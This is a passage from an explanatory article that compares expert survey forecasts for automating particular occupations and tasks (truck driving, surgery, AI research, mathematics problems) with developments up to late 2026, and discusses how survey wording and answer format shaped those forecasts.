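News coverage has a similar slant. VentureBeat used the task forecast for its headline, though the article also mentions the 10% chance for occupations by 2037. The Decoder reported both 50% years but described the later one as the likelihood of all occupations "being fully automated", which turns a forecast about what machines could do into one about what will happen to jobs. Grace and colleagues are partly to blame, since they wrote of "automating all human jobs in 120 years" in the abstract of their paper on the 2016 survey.

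The same confusion has reached policy advice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review that wrongly adds economic deployment to the definition of full automation, cites the 69-year gap as an example of how much forecasts differ by definition. The researchers were told to ignore adoption in both questions, so they never forecast how long it would take. But a policymaker reading the review could reasonably conclude that experts expect machines to match people at everything by mid-century and the economy to take another 70 years to absorb them, which would be comforting to anyone planning labour policy.

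## Forecasts for particular occupations and tasks, compared with events

The surveys also collected forecast dates for individual jobs and tasks. Some of those dates have passed or are close, so these forecasts can be checked long before one for 2116.

### Four occupations

Everyone who got the occupation question began by giving dates for four jobs. The organisers asked about "present-day occupations" (the wording in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire), so a job doesn't count as automatable just because employers cut it down to the parts machines can handle.

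Grace and colleagues show the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for these jobs in charts but don't state the years as numbers. The table therefore gives ranges for those rounds, worked out from the text and the order of the milestones in the charts. The last column compares the 50% answers in the fixed-probabilities format after removing the extremes, with the confidence interval in brackets.

| | 50% year, 2016 | 50% year, 2022 | 50% year, 2023 | Average shift, 2022 to 2023 |
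|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | Mid-2030s | Mid-2030s | None detectable |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Mid-2030s | Early or mid-2030s | 3.5 years earlier (1 to 6) |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | After 2053 | 6 years earlier (0.3 to 12) |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | Later than in 2023 | After surgeon, before 2116 | 22 years earlier (9 to 35) |

For the job of AI researcher, the 2016 paper by Grace and colleagues gives only regional forecasts: 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Each group was small, so the differences between them don't mean much.

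Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for automating the work of truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers. In 2016 they expected the automation of truck driving to take 11 years, and seven years later they still expected it to take more than ten. Between 2022 and 2023 the date for AI researchers moved by far the most of the four, which fits a year in which chatbots improved much more than self-driving trucks.

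The answer format makes more difference for jobs that are expected to be automated later. Some respondents named dates for given probabilities, and others named probabilities for given dates. In the 2016 medians that AI Impacts published, truck drivers reached a 50% chance of automation in ten years in both formats. For surgeons, it was 30 years in one format and 50 in the other. For AI researchers, people who named dates put a 10% chance 25 years away, while people who named probabilities gave 1% at 20 years and 10% only at 50.

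Respondents disagreed widely even about a familiar job. Adamczewski shows that in 2023 the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance that retail salespeople would be automatable by 2043, with the middle half of answers ranging from 30% to 90%. In the other format, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

Respondents also estimated when the job they had picked as one of the last to be automated would be automated. They most often picked jobs in computing, mathematics or the sciences. The average estimate for that job moved 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, with a confidence interval from 5 to 59 years. The forecast for full automation of labour also moved earlier, as would be expected if respondents were thinking about that job when they answered.

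### Truck driving and the year 2027

In spring 2025, the American self-driving company Aurora began hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. It soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the software still drove the truck.

The observer is irrelevant to the forecast, because the question excludes what manufacturers, regulators and customers will accept. The kind of driving matters much more, because a motorway between two Texan cities is close to the easiest route a truck driver gets. The present-day occupation also includes driving in snow, making city deliveries, reversing into awkward loading bays and securing the load, and machines have to do all of it for less than a driver costs. A motorway service is therefore only weak evidence that the whole job can be automated, though it is good evidence that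 part of it can.

The 2016 forecast gave truck driving an even chance of being automatable by 2027, so a miss would not mean the researchers had been unreasonable. They have already backed away from that date. The year 2036 will be a better test, because the median fixed-years respondent in 2016 gave a 75% chance within 20 years. If truck driving isn't automatable by then, that will be hard to attribute to bad luck.

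### AI research

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

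This measures how fast the models improve, not how much of a researcher's job a machine can do alone. Progress could double because AI does half of the work, or because it makes human researchers much more productive while they still make every important decision. The survey's definition requires "unaided machines", so however fast a laboratory makes progress, it doesn't meet the definition if people there are doing the research with AI.

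*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests work that is closer to an AI researcher's job. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts they had recruited. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. The efficiency of models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

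This result is impressive because choosing which experiment to run is supposed to be the part of research that takes judgement. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. A researcher also has to find a question worth asking, recognise, sometimes after months of work, that it was the wrong one, and persuade other people to fund the next one. Using less computing power on eight tasks also doesn't show that the whole job can be done more cheaply.

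So neither study shows that AI researcher can be fully automated as an occupation. Strictly speaking, the 2016 respondents have been right so far, since their median forecast in the fixed-years format was a 0% chance within ten years, and those ten years have passed. Their median forecast for 2036 was 1%. Now that a model can choose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts, that 1% looks far too low, and the 2016 dates of 2096 and later look hard to defend.

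### Tasks that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrow tasks, which are easier to check. The definition of feasibility is looser for tasks than for occupations. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if a top laboratory could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to, even if no one has done it yet.

In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that forecasts for the coming decade would provide evidence about how reliable the experts are. Respondents had expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks by the end of that decade, in mid-2026, most of them involving language, images, games or short programs. Ordinary AI models now translate, transcribe speech, answer factual questions, write history essays and code simple algorithms, so for much of the list the forecasts were about right or too late.

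The table compares some 2016 dates with those from 2023. Some of the 2023 entries are again ranges.

| Task | 50% year, 2016 | 50% year, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | By 2033 |
| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | After 2026 |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | By 2033 |
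| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2033 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | Between 2033 and 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | Not asked | After 2047 |
| Build a website that handles payments | Not asked | By 2028 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | Not asked | By 2028 |

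Grace and colleagues compared the forecast dates for 18 tasks across the survey rounds and found that 15 had moved later since 2016 and three had moved earlier. The three must be the best-seller, the Putnam and the publishable theorems, because only their 2023 ranges lie wholly before their 2016 dates. The date for the history essay therefore moved later, although ChatGPT had been available for almost a year by the 2023 survey.

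That result reflects the survey method more than the task of writing essays. The organisers kept all the old tasks on the list, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Respondents had no simple way to say that AI could already do a task, and the fitted curves start at zero probability on the day of the survey. This alone will tend to make forecasts too late for tasks that AI can already do or can nearly do.

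The forecast for laundry, by contrast, was too early. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to be able to do it in about 2022, but in October 2023 researchers still thought it was some years off.

Both tasks with dates by 2028 come from the 2023 list. One is to build a website, including secure payments, from a set of specifications, and the other is to fine-tune a model to improve its score on a chosen benchmark. In both, the AI gets no human input after the initial instructions. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and these two tasks fall within that range. The researchers' dates for them were reasonable, if a little cautious.

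### The unsolved problem

The biggest miss is in mathematics. In 2023, the organisers asked when an AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance until after 2047. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

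This doesn't meet the exact wording if the proof needed a lot of human steering. But the AI only has to solve one problem from a long list, and the task only has to be feasible for a top laboratory within a year. It would be very strange if the Riemann hypothesis had been solved with AI's help in 2026 and AI alone couldn't solve any problem on the list until the late 2040s.

Even in 2023, the date for solving a Millennium Prize problem was odd, because it came after 2047, the date for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better than human workers. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because human workers can't usually solve these problems either, so a machine could outperform them at every task and still fail at this one. That explanation doesn't work for surgeons and AI researchers, which are ordinary human jobs and also have dates after 2047.

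After ChatGPT's release, researchers revised their long-term forecasts far more than their forecasts for specific, nearer-term tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for human-level performance moved earlier by one to five decades, according to AI Impacts' summary, while the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average. The average date for publishable theorems hardly changed, with a confidence interval of about seven years either way.

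### What mathematics says about surgery and sales

A researcher whose dates for mathematics were much too late could still be right about surgeons. In mathematics and software, unlike most work, a computer can check many of the answers quickly, so an AI can attempt a proof a million times and keep the attempt that works. An AI can't practise surgery on patients this way. Physical work also needs hardware, and practice in the real world is slow and breaks things. In sales, the only real test of a conversation is the customer's reaction, and it may take weeks to know whether the customer is happy.

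In 2023, researchers expected a machine to be able to wire a new house before one could run a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference. The wiring task requires a robot to install everything from a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would get. The predicted order of the two tasks now looks likely to be wrong, because a model already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts do. Researchers seem to have overestimated how hard their own work is for machines, compared with manual work.

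This makes it difficult to correct the date for full automation by moving it earlier. If respondents were wrong to expect the last occupation to be in computing, mathematics or science, some other job comes last, perhaps surgery or electrical work. Respondents' dates for those jobs could be too early, as they were for laundry.

Success in mathematics and software could also bring forward the automation of physical jobs, because AI that can do most research can do research on robots. A more general form of this argument says that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave "about even" odds that this argument was broadly correct. Someone who accepts it should expect surgeons' work to be automated fairly soon after AI researchers' work, while someone who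 thinks robots need years of testing, whoever designs them, should expect a long gap. The record so far doesn't settle this, because AI research isn't fully automatable yet.

### Newer forecasts and other forecasters

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* updates the October 2023 answers with results from the 2024 round, whose respondents had also published at top AI venues. The paper's subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", so the general direction is again towards earlier dates, but the subtitle doesn't give a new date for full automation of labour.

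Most other forecasts give much earlier years than 2116, but they usually concern a different event. In an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, a machine counted as high-level machine intelligence if it could match or beat a *typical* person in *most* professions. This is far less demanding than full automation of labour, so the forecast date ought to be earlier even if everyone agreed about the technology.

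Grace and colleagues list several other forecasts. In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, was that the first general AI system would be built and announced in 2039. By 2025, the median had moved to 2031. Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 for artificial general intelligence. Two writers on AI safety also gave dates, Ajeya Cotra 2040 and Holden Karnofsky 2060. Karnofsky's date is for "transformative" AI, which could change the economy enormously while leaving some jobs that only people can do.

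Forecasts from explicit models vary even more than people's. A model that starts from the computing power of the brain gives a median of 2052, one based on copying a human brain in software gives 2064, and one that counts the insights still needed gives a date after the year 3000. With such a wide spread, the models give little reason to prefer 2047 to 2116 or the reverse.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but predicted that models would score only 32%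 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Todd's result matches what happened to the survey's mathematics forecasts, and it is a good reason to doubt that the researchers' late dates are the cautious choice. But the forecasts he scored covered only a year or two and concerned things such as benchmark scores and company revenue. No driving or surgery forecast could have come due in that time, so his scoring can't show whether experts also underestimate how fast physical work will be automated.

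Forecasts of job losses are different from forecasts of full automation. In a 2023 Gallup poll that Grace and colleagues cite, 75% of the American public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A person could agree and still accept the survey's forecast of 2116 for the full automation of labour. By the survey's dates, machines will probably be able to do the work of truck drivers and retail salespeople in the 2030s. If employers adopted them quickly, a very large number of people could lose their jobs some 80 years before full automation.
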